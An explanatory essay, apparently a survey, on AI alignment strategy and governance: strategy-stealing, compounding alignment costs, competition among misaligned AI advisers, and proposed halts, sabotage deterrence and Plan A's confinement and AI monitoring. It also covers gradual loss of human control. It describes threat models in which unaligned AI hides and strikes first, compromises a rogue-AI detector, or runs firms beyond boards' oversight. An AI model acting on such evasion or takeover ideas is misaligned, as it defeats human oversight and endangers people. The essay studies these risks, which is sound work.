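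An expected hundredth of all influence could mean that the unaligned AI is certain to end up with 1% of it, or that it has a 1% chance of ending up with all of it. Christiano measures existential risk by the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost, which is the same in both cases. Someone who wants a safe outcome above all should still care about the difference. A permanent minority of misaligned systems might be tolerable, but a chance that they take everything is less acceptable, particularly if people have to run that risk repeatedly.

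Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, objected that the assumption works more like a goal. Nobody knows whether humans can copy every strategy, so the practical advice is to do research that would let them. He considered this good advice only if that goal is not too hard to achieve and a proportionate share of influence would give people most of what they really want. Otherwise, he wrote, it would make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to stop all unaligned AI, or to get the world's governments to stop it. Christiano replied that he had meant the assumption as a premise for arguments, but would welcome a better name for the research goal.

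### Where copying fails

The most basic exception is that alignment itself fails. If only unaligned systems can think at the highest level, they can find strategies that people can't copy. Christiano's post lists ten other ways the assumption could fail, some of which would remain even if aligning a system took no extra resources and didn't reduce its capabilities.

One problem is that humans are fragile. An unaligned AI could threaten to kill people, but people may have no equivalent threat to make, because the AI does not need air, food or a tolerable climate. The side with 1% might also hide and strike first, as in Herd's scenario, while the majority would have to find its opponent before it could attack. How serious this is depends on the balance between attack and defence.

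People may also care less about the long run than an unaligned system does. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss. If people devote only half of their 90% to the long run, while the unaligned side devotes all of its 10%, the aligned share of long-run influence falls to 82%. It then stays there, because what people set aside can grow as fast as anyone else's. Wei Dai was not sure the loss would happen only once. Even if it did, he thought humanity could lose much of what it might later wish it had kept.

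As an exception, Christiano added in the discussion that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. That would be worse than dropping out of the competition because it would make the other side larger.

Wei Dai's deeper objection is about corrigible systems, which let their users correct or stop them. A corrigible system respects what its user wants now, even when the user is mistaken. An unaligned system doesn't have to, and it can exploit the user's mistakes. Dai asks how the user's own system could copy an unaligned system's strategy and still defer to the user, if that strategy is too subtle for the user to understand.

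Christiano answered that he had a broad instruction in mind. The user would ask the system to gain flexible influence and keep the user in control of it, and would let the system choose the means. Wei Dai replied that this seemed to mix two meanings of "preferences". In Christiano's earlier writing, a safe system served narrow preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. To be competitive, it now had to serve very broad ones. Christiano said that the narrow examples described one step in training. The system people eventually used would learn from a still smarter AI and serve the preferences its user would have after reflection.

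This answer removes the contradiction, but a user who does not understand the strategy still has to trust that the system has correctly predicted what they would approve of after reflection. Christiano thinks a well-calibrated system would be right on average. But as the competition depends more on strategies that people cannot follow, they become less able to check the system's predictions, and a small error in alignment matters more.

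Some researchers use "strategy-stealing" to mean that an AI system is equally good at pursuing all the things its users might want. If systems are much better at raising a company's profits than at helping people decide how to live, aims that are easy to specify will gain influence relative to other aims, even if every system obeys its owner.

### When a small disadvantage compounds

Copying a strategy preserves the aligned side's share only if the copy works as well as the original. An alignment tax makes the copy work slightly worse, and how much share the aligned side loses depends on whether the tax recurs. Suppose aligned systems start with 90% of all resources. If alignment wastes a fifth of those resources once and has no further effect, the aligned share drops to about 88% and then holds steady. If alignment instead slows growth, the share keeps falling.

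Let *g* be the gap between the two sides' growth rates, with growth compounding continuously. The aligned side starts with nine times as much as the unaligned side, and after *t* years this ratio has shrunk to 9*e*^(−*gt*). The aligned share of the total is therefore

9*e*^(−*gt*) / (1 + 9*e*^(−*gt*)),

and it reaches one half after (ln 9)/*g* years, or about 2.2 divided by the gap.

| Growth gap, percentage points a year | Aligned share after 10 years | After 30 years | Years until it falls to 50% |
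|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 87% | 220 |
| 5 | 85% | 67% | 44 |
| 10 | 77% | 31% | 22 |
| 20 | 55% | 2% | 11 |

With a ten-point gap, the aligned side still holds 77% after a decade but is well below half by the thirtieth year. If it began with 99%, the same gap would halve its share of the total after about 46 years, only about twice as long as with the original starting share. Cutting the gap to one point would give it ten times as long. Over long periods, research that lowers the recurring cost of alignment therefore helps more than efforts to gain a bigger head start.

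The number of years the aligned side keeps its majority also depends on how fast the economy grows. Suppose alignment slows growth by a tenth. In an economy that grows 3% a year, the gap is 0.3 percentage points, and the aligned side keeps its majority for over 700 years. If AI raises growth to 100% a year, the gap is ten points and the majority lasts 22 years. In both cases, the unaligned side's resources have grown about 3.5 billionfold by the time it catches up.

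Christiano measures time by how much thinking and acting gets done. He expects aligned systems to have the equivalent of many human generations to improve alignment methods, strengthen defences and negotiate, even if only a few calendar years pass. A majority that lasts 22 years in a very fast economy could therefore be enough if the aligned systems use the time to reduce the tax. However, the calculation ignores conflict. If misaligned systems can win a war with 20% of the world's resources, it doesn't matter when they reach 50%.

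### Competition among misaligned systems

Christiano assumes that the majority's systems are aligned. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a person can do equally well with several systems that are all misaligned, but in different ways.

Their main example is a doctor who consults medical AI models made by drug companies. Each model's objective includes patients' recovery, but also prescriptions of its own company's drugs. Suppose there are three companies, every available treatment is a drug made by one of them, and each model values treatments as the doctor does, except that it adds 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to its own company's drugs. Averaging the three models' values gives every drug the same bonus of 0.1, so the average ranks the treatments exactly as the doctor does, even though every model is biased.

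The general condition allows unequal weights and some error. Write *u*(*a*, *y*) for the value to the user of taking action *a* when the true state of the world is *y*, and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ for the values that the *k* AI providers attach to the same outcome. There must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to one, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and state

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

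Some weighted average of the providers' aims must match the user's aims to within ε, apart from a constant. The set of all weighted averages of the providers' aims is called their convex hull. The providers first commit to how their models will converse, which resembles releasing a model with fixed weights. The user then sees these commitments, consults the models and acts. The outcome of interest is a Nash equilibrium, in which no provider can gain by changing its own model while the others keep theirs.

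Collina and colleagues prove that in such an equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with one perfectly aligned model. If the doctor were doing worse than that, any company could make the doctor better off by releasing the model that a perfectly aligned company would build. Since the doctor's interests nearly match a weighted average of the companies' interests, that average would rise too, so at least one company would gain by switching. The original situation would then not be an equilibrium. The bound is 2ε rather than ε because the average may differ from the doctor's interests by ε both before and after the switch.

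The proof requires that the result be the same whichever company makes the switch. This holds if a perfectly aligned model could teach the user the best action, because users will act on that knowledge whoever supplied it. It also holds, with no further condition, if the user tests all the models and then relies only on the one that serves them best. A third version covers imperfectly rational users, who report their beliefs honestly and choose better actions more often but not always. Their guarantee is weaker because their errors of estimation and choice are subtracted from it, and it requires that their knowledge largely overlap with the models'.

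Competition cannot correct a preference that all the companies share. If the doctor in the medical example can also prescribe nothing, the companies' preferences for their own drugs still cancel out, but their common preference for selling drugs remains. The average adds 0.1 to every drug and nothing to abstaining, and no choice of weights removes this bias. The best available match has an error of 0.05, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.1.

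The same problem affects the hope that alignment errors will average out. Collina and colleagues show that if each model's values equal the user's plus independent random errors that average zero, a large enough group of models will satisfy the condition with high probability. With ten actions, ten states and a tolerated error of 0.1, their formula requires about 415 models for 95% confidence. There are far fewer leading developers, and they use similar data and methods, so their models' errors are unlikely to be independent. If training tends to make every powerful system seek control, averaging across systems will not remove that tendency.

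The experiments support the idea that a mixture can match people better than any of its parts. In one, a language model instructed to answer as an ordinary person rated 1,000 ethical scenarios, and 100 reworded versions of those instructions stood in for imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. With average human film ratings as the target, the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on the method. On the film ratings, an unweighted average did worse than the best single version, so the weights mattered. On American opinion surveys, mixtures of nine language models also matched individual respondents more closely than any one model did. The film and survey results are better evidence than the ethical ratings, because the "human" in the ethical experiment was a prompted model.

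Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games with three to nine actions and up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases adding a second provider significantly improved the user's result. So even a small market can help, at least when its providers have the right mix of biases. But they call their analysis highly stylised. Real providers might not reach an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games, real users cannot make perfect use of what models tell them, and different users want different things.

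The model's most important limit for safety is that its AI systems can only influence the user by talking, and the user always takes the final action. The theorem is therefore encouraging for a world in which people still make the decisions and misaligned systems compete to advise them. It does not cover Christiano's 100 billion workers, who run the factories and armies and could act without permission.

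### Can aligned systems be strong enough?

Christiano believes he and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about whether competitive alignment is possible, meaning whether aligned systems can match unaligned ones at everything. He reads Yudkowsky as thinking that an AI system must be confined to a narrow task to be safe, which would make competitive alignment impossible. Christiano replies that society has spent very little effort on the problem, so nobody knows how hard it is, and that one institute's failure to solve it is weak evidence that it is hard.

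Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who leans towards Yudkowsky's side, responds with one of his arguments. If a rocket's designers overlook something important, the rocket is far more likely to explode than to turn out unexpectedly efficient. Ignorance should therefore make people more worried about reaching a narrow target such as human flourishing. This is a fair reply to people who find uncertainty reassuring, but it does not justify Yudkowsky's confidence that competitive alignment will fail.

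Kosoy also gives a technical reason to expect an alignment tax. Many of the methods Christiano favours train a system to imitate people. To imitate an answer, a model has to predict its spelling and style as well as its content, even if the user only cares whether it is correct. A well-designed system that aimed directly at correct answers could succeed with far fewer resources. Developers commonly improve imitators by rewarding good results, but Kosoy argues that the system then no longer simulates a person and loses the safety imitation was supposed to provide. In 2022, Christiano thought progress in language models had raised the chance that imitating human thought would be economically competitive to something like 50%, which is encouraging for a research programme but low for a plan on which everyone's survival depends.

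One commenter who defended Yudkowsky's position argued that even perfect competitiveness would not be enough, because a defender of equal ability still loses if attackers have the advantage. On this view, the first aligned system would have to carry out a pivotal act at once. Christiano compared the problem to terrorism, which also becomes more dangerous as technology advances. He expects people to respond with protective technology, with laws and treaties that restrict the most destructive inventions, and eventually perhaps with a strong world government. He accepts that some central authority may one day be necessary, but denies that an AI laboratory has to create it by force. He expects aligned systems to do a great deal of thinking and negotiating before it becomes necessary.

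Kosoy partly shares his dislike of the term "pivotal act" and prefers the term "AI defence system" for a defence against unaligned AI. This term leaves open whether the system has one owner or many and whether it acts once or continuously. But it still requires, as Yudkowsky does, that aligned AI be capable enough to provide that defence. Aligned systems that match their unaligned rivals at office and factory work would not meet this requirement if they could not also detect and stop the most dangerous of those rivals.

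She also doubts that the strongest systems will arrive as gradually as Christiano expects. He had modelled progress as a hyperbola, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of present ability. Such growth is smooth but becomes explosive at a definite date. Kosoy suggests that there may be two such curves, one for AI that helps with research in ordinary ways and another for AI designed to improve itself as effectively as possible. The second starts lower and overtakes the first. The growth rate may jump where the curves cross, even though ability does not. If the new kind of AI turns ability into further progress ten times as effectively, an explosion that seemed five years away is then six months away.

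In that case, an alignment method has to remain competitive on the new curve. If a method carries almost no penalty for today's assistants but fails for systems designed to improve themselves, the aligned side would lose its majority just before it mattered most. Researchers who follow Christiano should therefore measure the alignment tax on the most capable autonomous systems they can safely test, and check whether it grows with ability. Kosoy thinks any realistic solution may carry some penalty, and that the larger it is, the more heavily people will have to rely on governments to keep unaligned systems from coming first.

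## Many institutions can change course together

Critch's pivotal process is meant to keep unaligned systems from coming first without giving any single institution power over all the others.

### The AI immune system

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch gives the example of an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of emitters can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running AI agents outside human control. A single company that imposed this system on the world would be performing a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, one firm might design the emitters while several states install them on their own territory and others repair the software. Critch uses the example to show that the same result can come about in either way, and doesn't claim that the system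 would be enough to make the world safe.

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no act weak enough to be safe could stop every dangerous AI project. But he concludes that no single actor should try to wield the necessary power, because it is so dangerous. A process can go piece by piece instead of changing the whole world at once. It also avoids the trouble with rivals and recruits that he expects at any laboratory planning a pivotal act. Even the laboratory's chief executive would have reason to fear its developers, who might turn an AI system on their own employer for the greater good. Critch admits that the process involves a great many coordination problems. He considers it safer and more practical than a single act, but does not predict that it will succeed.

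Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded mild because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He called the operator a "world global dictatorship" and asked whether it would stay friendly to its citizens. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

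Other readers found practical problems. One argued that engineers can make some systems almost impossible to hack by fixing their code permanently, limiting their connections and having several computers check one another. Another doubted that a detector of rogue AI could be that simple, because it has to process a lot of data and receive regular updates. An AI system that compromised the detector could stay hidden until it had shielded its own computers from the pulse. False alarms would also be dangerous. If the emitters are in practice missiles with small warheads, and the suspected system is in Russia or China, an American emitter would have to fire at another nuclear power.

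Much of Yudkowsky's criticism still applies. Any arrangement that reliably stops dangerous AI needs people to watch for it and use force against it, even if states divide the work. But dividing the work changes who holds the power. If China operates the emitters in China, the United States operates those in America, and each inspects the other's, neither has to accept the other's rule. The arrangement doesn't require a world dictatorship as long as few countries can build dangerous AI and those countries take part willingly, though any that refused would still face coercion.

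Another critic pointed out that "safer" can mean less likely to cause a disaster or more likely to prevent one, and that a process may be safer than an act in the first sense but less safe in the second. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they avoided harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the disease. Critch makes a good case that a process is less likely to cause a disaster. Whether it also prevents disasters depends on how quickly the institutions act and how well their measures work.

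### Why rivals might agree to hold back

States will join such a process only if they think it serves them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that even the country most likely to win a race would be better off holding back. They accept much of what supporters of racing believe, including that AI as capable as the best humans in every field may arrive soon, but reject the conclusion that a country should speed up its own AI development to build such AI before its rivals.

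The paper describes five possible catastrophes. Misaligned systems could take over, or people could misuse aligned ones to dominate others. A country could attack a rival that was about to pull ahead. Rapid disruptions could pile up until society could no longer recover. People could also gradually hand over power to AI systems because competition rewards those who do. Solving alignment removes only the danger of a misaligned takeover. Preventing the other four requires political agreements, new laws and changes in how institutions work, all of which take time and public discussion. A race leaves less time and encourages secrecy.

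AI could also destabilize nuclear deterrence. AI that located submarines and mobile missile launchers would make a first strike more tempting, and a country that merely suspected its rival of having such AI might keep its own weapons readier to launch.

Racing also makes technical safety research less useful. Much of this research measures whether a system is dangerous, but the results help little if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping. If a race doubles the speed of AI development, a more capable generation replaces each generation of systems in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it for safety work.

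Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use numbers to illustrate the choice between racing and holding back. On the view they oppose, a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Racing is then better whatever the rival does. They lower the score for both racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the score for racing alone to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They raise the score for both holding back to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. With these changes, holding back has the higher expected score if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in three.

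The scores are only meant to rank the outcomes, so the one-third should not be taken literally. But they show that the most important adjustment is raising the score for mutual restraint above 3. If it stayed at 3, holding back could at best equal racing, and only if the rival was certain to hold back too. The case for restraint therefore depends on cooperation having large benefits of its own.

It also depends on the rival being open to influence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic and warn that a country that races can provoke its rival to race too. In 2025 they cited modest government investment, the movement of researchers between countries and the free release of many leading models as signs that no race had begun. Trump's insistence in September 2026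 on staying ahead of China makes that claim harder to defend, although a leader who wants to win may still bargain.

Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that AI needs regulation however hard alignment is. If nobody can align powerful AI, governments have to stop everyone from building it. If somebody can, governments still have to stop the many others who could run such AI without safety measures, deliberately or by mistake. Barten thinks the rules would be almost the same in both cases. One critic replied that aligned systems with a head start could build up so much industry and security that later misaligned ones would pose little threat. Barten answered that people would probably be too frightened to let even aligned AI grow that powerful. If he is right, the political work would still be necessary after a technical solution to alignment.

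### Halt, sabotage or slow down

The strictest proposal is the treaty-based halt that Yudkowsky now favours. He and Nate Soares called for it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, prohibit research towards superintelligence, and keep an updated list of permitted work. It would also track AI chips and check what their owners use them for.

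The version that accompanied the book relied on a highly centralised international authority. In the later draft, the leading states would do most of the checking with their existing intelligence services, and an international body would help them coordinate. The halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely. The team accepts that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs, but it considers a race to superintelligence worse.

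Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that such restraint can last without a threat behind it, because militaries want the abilities that a moratorium would prohibit and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose deterrence through sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so the rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this has little reason to begin.

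A state can sabotage a rival's AI projects in escalating steps. It starts by spying on the developers. It can then secretly corrupt their training data or make their chips fail more often, and later openly attack a data centre's cooling and power supply. The next steps are missile strikes and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of these attacks already acts as a deterrent by default, since data centres are hard to hide or protect, and building one underground takes three to five times as long. To keep this deterrence stable, they want states to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that separate ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. An AI inspector might protect a facility's secrets by reporting only whether it complied.

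States can threaten sabotage without a treaty, but the threat could fail dangerously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if developers learn to resist cyberattacks, missiles will be the only means of sabotage left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a forbidden system there. Deterrence also requires every important leader to understand and believe the threat. And states that prepare their AI systems to prevail over adversaries may train them to seek power, which would make misalignment more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still leave the option open, because sabotage might buy time for an agreement.

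*AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends rather than expects. In it, American and Chinese intervention delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the aim is to spread what might otherwise happen in a single year over perhaps a decade.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but speaks only for himself, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of the chips, which they would move to licensed data centres that both sides can audit. Companies keep training and selling AI there, under a capability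 limit that the two countries raise together. China has reason to accept because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

In the mid-2030s, the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Developers do not yet assume that AI systems at this level are aligned, so they confine them to guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and other AI systems watch everything they do. The confined systems then work on alignment. Once people are very certain that this work has succeeded, perhaps around 2040, they give AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy. For anyone who counts lasting human control as part of a safe outcome, giving AI the final say is itself a serious risk, because a mistake at that point may be impossible to correct.

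Buteau points out in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the plan is also meant to prevent a small group of executives, officials or states from monopolising superintelligence. The scenario makes AI research public and lets many companies and countries catch up with the leaders.

Amodei's three steps for pacing the frontier require the least agreement at the start, because the first step involves only the leading companies and authoritarian states are included last. Plan A includes China from the beginning.

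| Proposal | Who acts | What they restrict | How they check compliance | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty-based halt | A coalition led by the United States and China | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Chip tracking, inspections and national intelligence | A way to develop superintelligence safely |
| Mutual sabotage | Rival states, each acting for itself | Projects that could bring one state dominance or escape control | Espionage, supplemented by inspections | No fixed end, though it should not last for decades |
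| Plan A | The United States and China, joined later by others | AI ability, under a ceiling that rises in steps | Joint audits of licensed data centres | Confidence in alignment, perhaps around 2040 |
| Amodei's pacing | Leading companies, then democracies, then authoritarian states | The speed of progress | Outside evaluators inside each company | No fixed end |

The last column is the least developed part of all four. MIRI's team and the AI Futures Project both make the end depend on a judgement about safety that the participants will have strong reasons to dispute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half of a deal. The plan describes in detail how governments would see all use of computing power and how each could destroy the other's if the agreement broke down, but it lacks procedures for making decisions. Without a suitable rule for disagreements, either country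 could hold AI back indefinitely if raising the ceiling requires both to consent, or restart the race if keeping the ceiling in place does.

A badly run slowdown could also waste the time it gains. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that chips may accumulate during the slowdown and cause a faster, more dangerous takeoff later, and that leaders may use up their political support for a pause too early. It says a crude slowdown is probably better than none, but expects a bigger improvement from managing the slowdown well. It estimates a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out a ten-year version of Plan A well. That is the author's personal estimate, and it assumes good management, which would be the hardest part to achieve.

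### Can such limits last?

Past arms control suggests that rivals can cooperate when each fears the same danger, and that a deal can last for the ten or fifteen years that Plan A requires. Alexander recalls that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals for decades before tensions over Ukraine undid them, though the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Hendrycks and colleagues note that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. But no arms treaty has made countries open their most valuable new industry to their main competitor.

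Plan A is supposed to work even if each side cheats as much as it can. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that any such system requires trust, because the two countries would still have to trust the first declarations of how many chips exist, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and the bodies that settle disputes. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. The technical obstacles may be temporary, since *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that checking on data centres could become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Friedman's political objection is harder to meet, because verification cannot give a country a reason to stay in an agreement once its leaders or its relative power have changed.

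Limits on computing power also weaken as training methods improve. Suppose a treaty holds everyone to 1% of the computing power needed to train a dangerous system, and better methods halve that requirement every year. The limit stops working after 6.6 years. Making it ten times stricter adds only 3.3 years. If the requirement took two years to halve, the original limit would last 13.3 years. Slowing research on training methods can therefore buy more time than tightening the limit, which supports the decision by MIRI's team to restrict research as well. Research restrictions are hard to enforce, though, because ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

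The same arithmetic applies to the 1.5% of chips that Plan A's inspectors would miss. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every year, those chips could do after about six years what takes all the world's AI chips today. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to set off explosive self-improvement. The group must be assuming either that progress is slower or that explosive self-improvement needs more computing power than all of today's chips provide. Publishing AI research could shorten the time, because the secret project could use it too. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

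Cheaper training also makes enforcement more intrusive. As long as dangerous AI needs huge data centres, inspectors can leave ordinary computers alone. If a university's equipment becomes enough to train it, governments will have to watch far more people or let the limits fail. Yudkowsky's question about monitoring every computer in the world would then no longer be an exaggeration. Alexander accepts that completely stopping the trend towards cheaper training might require authoritarian measures, and Plan A sets a deadline partly to avoid them.

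One of Barten's critics feared that any authority able to prevent forbidden AI permanently could also suppress dissidents or enrich its members, and that nobody could remove it. Barten thinks people would keep their democracies and freedom of expression, because the rules would bind only some industries and researchers. MIRI's team accepts that its agreement creates some authoritarian risk, but judges this smaller than the risk on the present course.

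The risk of abuse seems to depend more on who enforces the limits, and for how long, than on how strict they are. Two rival governments that audit each other are less able to abuse their power than a single world authority, though they could still collude against everyone else. A ten-year agreement also gives them less time to entrench themselves than an indefinite one. On both counts, Plan A is less threatening than a permanent global ban, at least until AI gets the final say. An indefinite halt needs stronger protection against abuse, such as regular renewal votes and courts that can overrule the inspectors.

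### Agreements and laws in October 2026

Leading companies have sometimes paused training voluntarily, but the main agreements and laws of 2026 do not limit how capable companies may make their systems or how fast. Reuters reported in September that China and the United States had reached a consensus on holding an AI dialogue. Washington also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and the next exchange is due by November. This commits the two governments to talk but gives neither the right to inspect the other's data centres, a right that both MIRI's draft and Plan A would require.

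On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, each company promises to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It opens companies to outside scrutiny in a way similar to Amodei's plan, but lacks that plan's agreement to slow down.

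The European Union's AI Act has more force. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can fine those that don't comply and require them to withdraw a model from the European market, but it cannot stop them from training the same model elsewhere. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

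In the United States, the binding rules come from individual states. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. These laws could give governments earlier warning of a dangerous system, but they don't limit how quickly developers can build more powerful AI.

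## Aligned systems can still produce a bad outcome

The laws and agreements of 2026 mostly concern how developers test, protect and report on their systems. A developer could comply with all of them, build a system that does exactly what its owner wants, and still contribute to a disaster. Some researchers therefore think that aligning each system to its owner is not the main obstacle to a safe outcome. Competition may slowly push people out of decision-making, a small group may use obedient systems to seize power, or people may use them to do harm.

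### No advance is safe in itself

Critch argued in 2024 that no field of AI research, including alignment, is so plainly helpful that its researchers don't need to worry about company ethics or geopolitics. Whether an idea makes people safer depends on who receives it and what they do with it.

An obedient system will help its user build a dangerous one, and programmers already use obedient coding assistants to develop AI. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, helps developers understand what they are building and so build it faster. A truthful system will give correct answers to someone designing an unsafe one. Critch asks researchers to form a "social model", an explicit picture of how people, companies and governments will use a result, rather than stop their work. He admits he has no simple rule for forming one.

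One reader replied that some technical work is overwhelmingly positive, such as public demonstrations of how easily people can strip the safeguards from an open model. Another pointed out that this benefit comes from publishing the findings. If a disreputable company kept the same findings private, they would only help the company get around safeguards. This exchange supports Critch's argument, since the technical work is the same in both cases and only the audience differs.

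A more serious objection is that obedience may still help on average. If AI that nobody controls is much more likely to destroy the world than AI that obeys the wrong people, research on obedience is worth doing even if it speeds up AI, and researchers need not predict every use of it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that people lose control of AI and, if they keep control, a 20% chance that somebody misuses it to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is 52%. Research that halves the chance of losing control lowers the total to 36% if the chance of misuse stays the same, and does net harm only if it more than doubles the chance of misuse. But if the chance of losing control is only 10% before the research, the total is 28%, and the same research does net harm if it raises the chance of misuse from 20% to just over 24%.

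The objection is therefore sound for someone who thinks loss of control is the larger danger, but Critch worries more about failures that do not begin with a single misaligned system.

### The Production Web

Critch described one such failure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, software companies sell an AI assistant that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers find that it can direct staff in their place, and companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies trade materials, construction and utilities with one another until the group, which Critch calls the Production Web, can operate without anyone outside it. Within a few years, most of these companies replace all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

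At first few people have reason to complain, because the firms sell many cheap goods. These goods also protect the firms in court, since competition law judges firms by their effect on consumers. Regulators cannot follow the transactions, and even the firms' boards can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the factories, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The firms then gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

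Critch retells the story twice with the same ending, first with engineers losing their jobs before managers, then with banks that automate and regulators who demand detailed reports. In the third version, countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it continues if someone drops out and that it hardly matters who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone can lead, and a member who wanders off soon rejoins the others, so persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to stay away. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's system would not stop the Production Web, but reducing the competitive pressure might.

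Kosoy and Christiano objected that the firms in the story seem to be misaligned in the ordinary sense. Christiano asked why an aligned AI chief executive would not tell its board where things were heading, or try to secure food and oxygen for shareholders who were running out of them. Critch answered that the board gives up control. Meetings with the AI executive slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without meeting first. The executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board insists. Every board would prefer that all boards kept checking their executives' decisions, but none wants to be the only one doing so.

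This answer makes the story consistent with obedient AI, but the story still requires careful firms to be at a serious disadvantage. Christiano thinks a firm can grow nearly as fast as its rivals while its owners decide what to do with the proceeds, so respecting human values puts it at very little disadvantage. Critch accepts that the long-run disadvantage is tiny but expects ruthless firms to gain a larger advantage early on, before anyone has agreed to restrain them. As the earlier calculation of compounding growth showed, how much this matters depends on how large that advantage is and how long it lasts.

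### Losing influence over the economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why people might be unable to reverse such a process. People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and this need restrains them even when nobody protests. Kulveit and colleagues think this restraint may matter more than deliberate influence, and that people underrate it because they have never seen the world without it. AI that does the same work better and more cheaply would remove institutions' need for people.

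People earn money by working, and their spending decides much of what firms produce. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, most of this income no longer reaches workers. Unless governments redistribute wealth on an unprecedented scale, people also lose much of their influence over what the economy produces.

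Each firm has good reason to take part anyway. It can copy an AI worker for the cost of the computing power, run it day and night, and avoid minimum wages and social security contributions. Once firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they invest less in learning it, which makes AI more likely to take it over. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so people could miss the danger while they prosper. People might remain rich in absolute terms while AI systems direct a growing share of all resources. In a worse case, AI operations would outbid people for land and energy, and many would struggle to afford necessities.

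Culture also depends on people, who spread ideas and habits by adopting and repeating them. Ideas and habits that ruin the communities that hold them tend to disappear with those communities, which limits how harmful a successful ideology can be. This limit weakens if AI systems create, select and pass on much of what people read, and become one another's audience. They could also test persuasive messages faster than people learn to resist them.

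An early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

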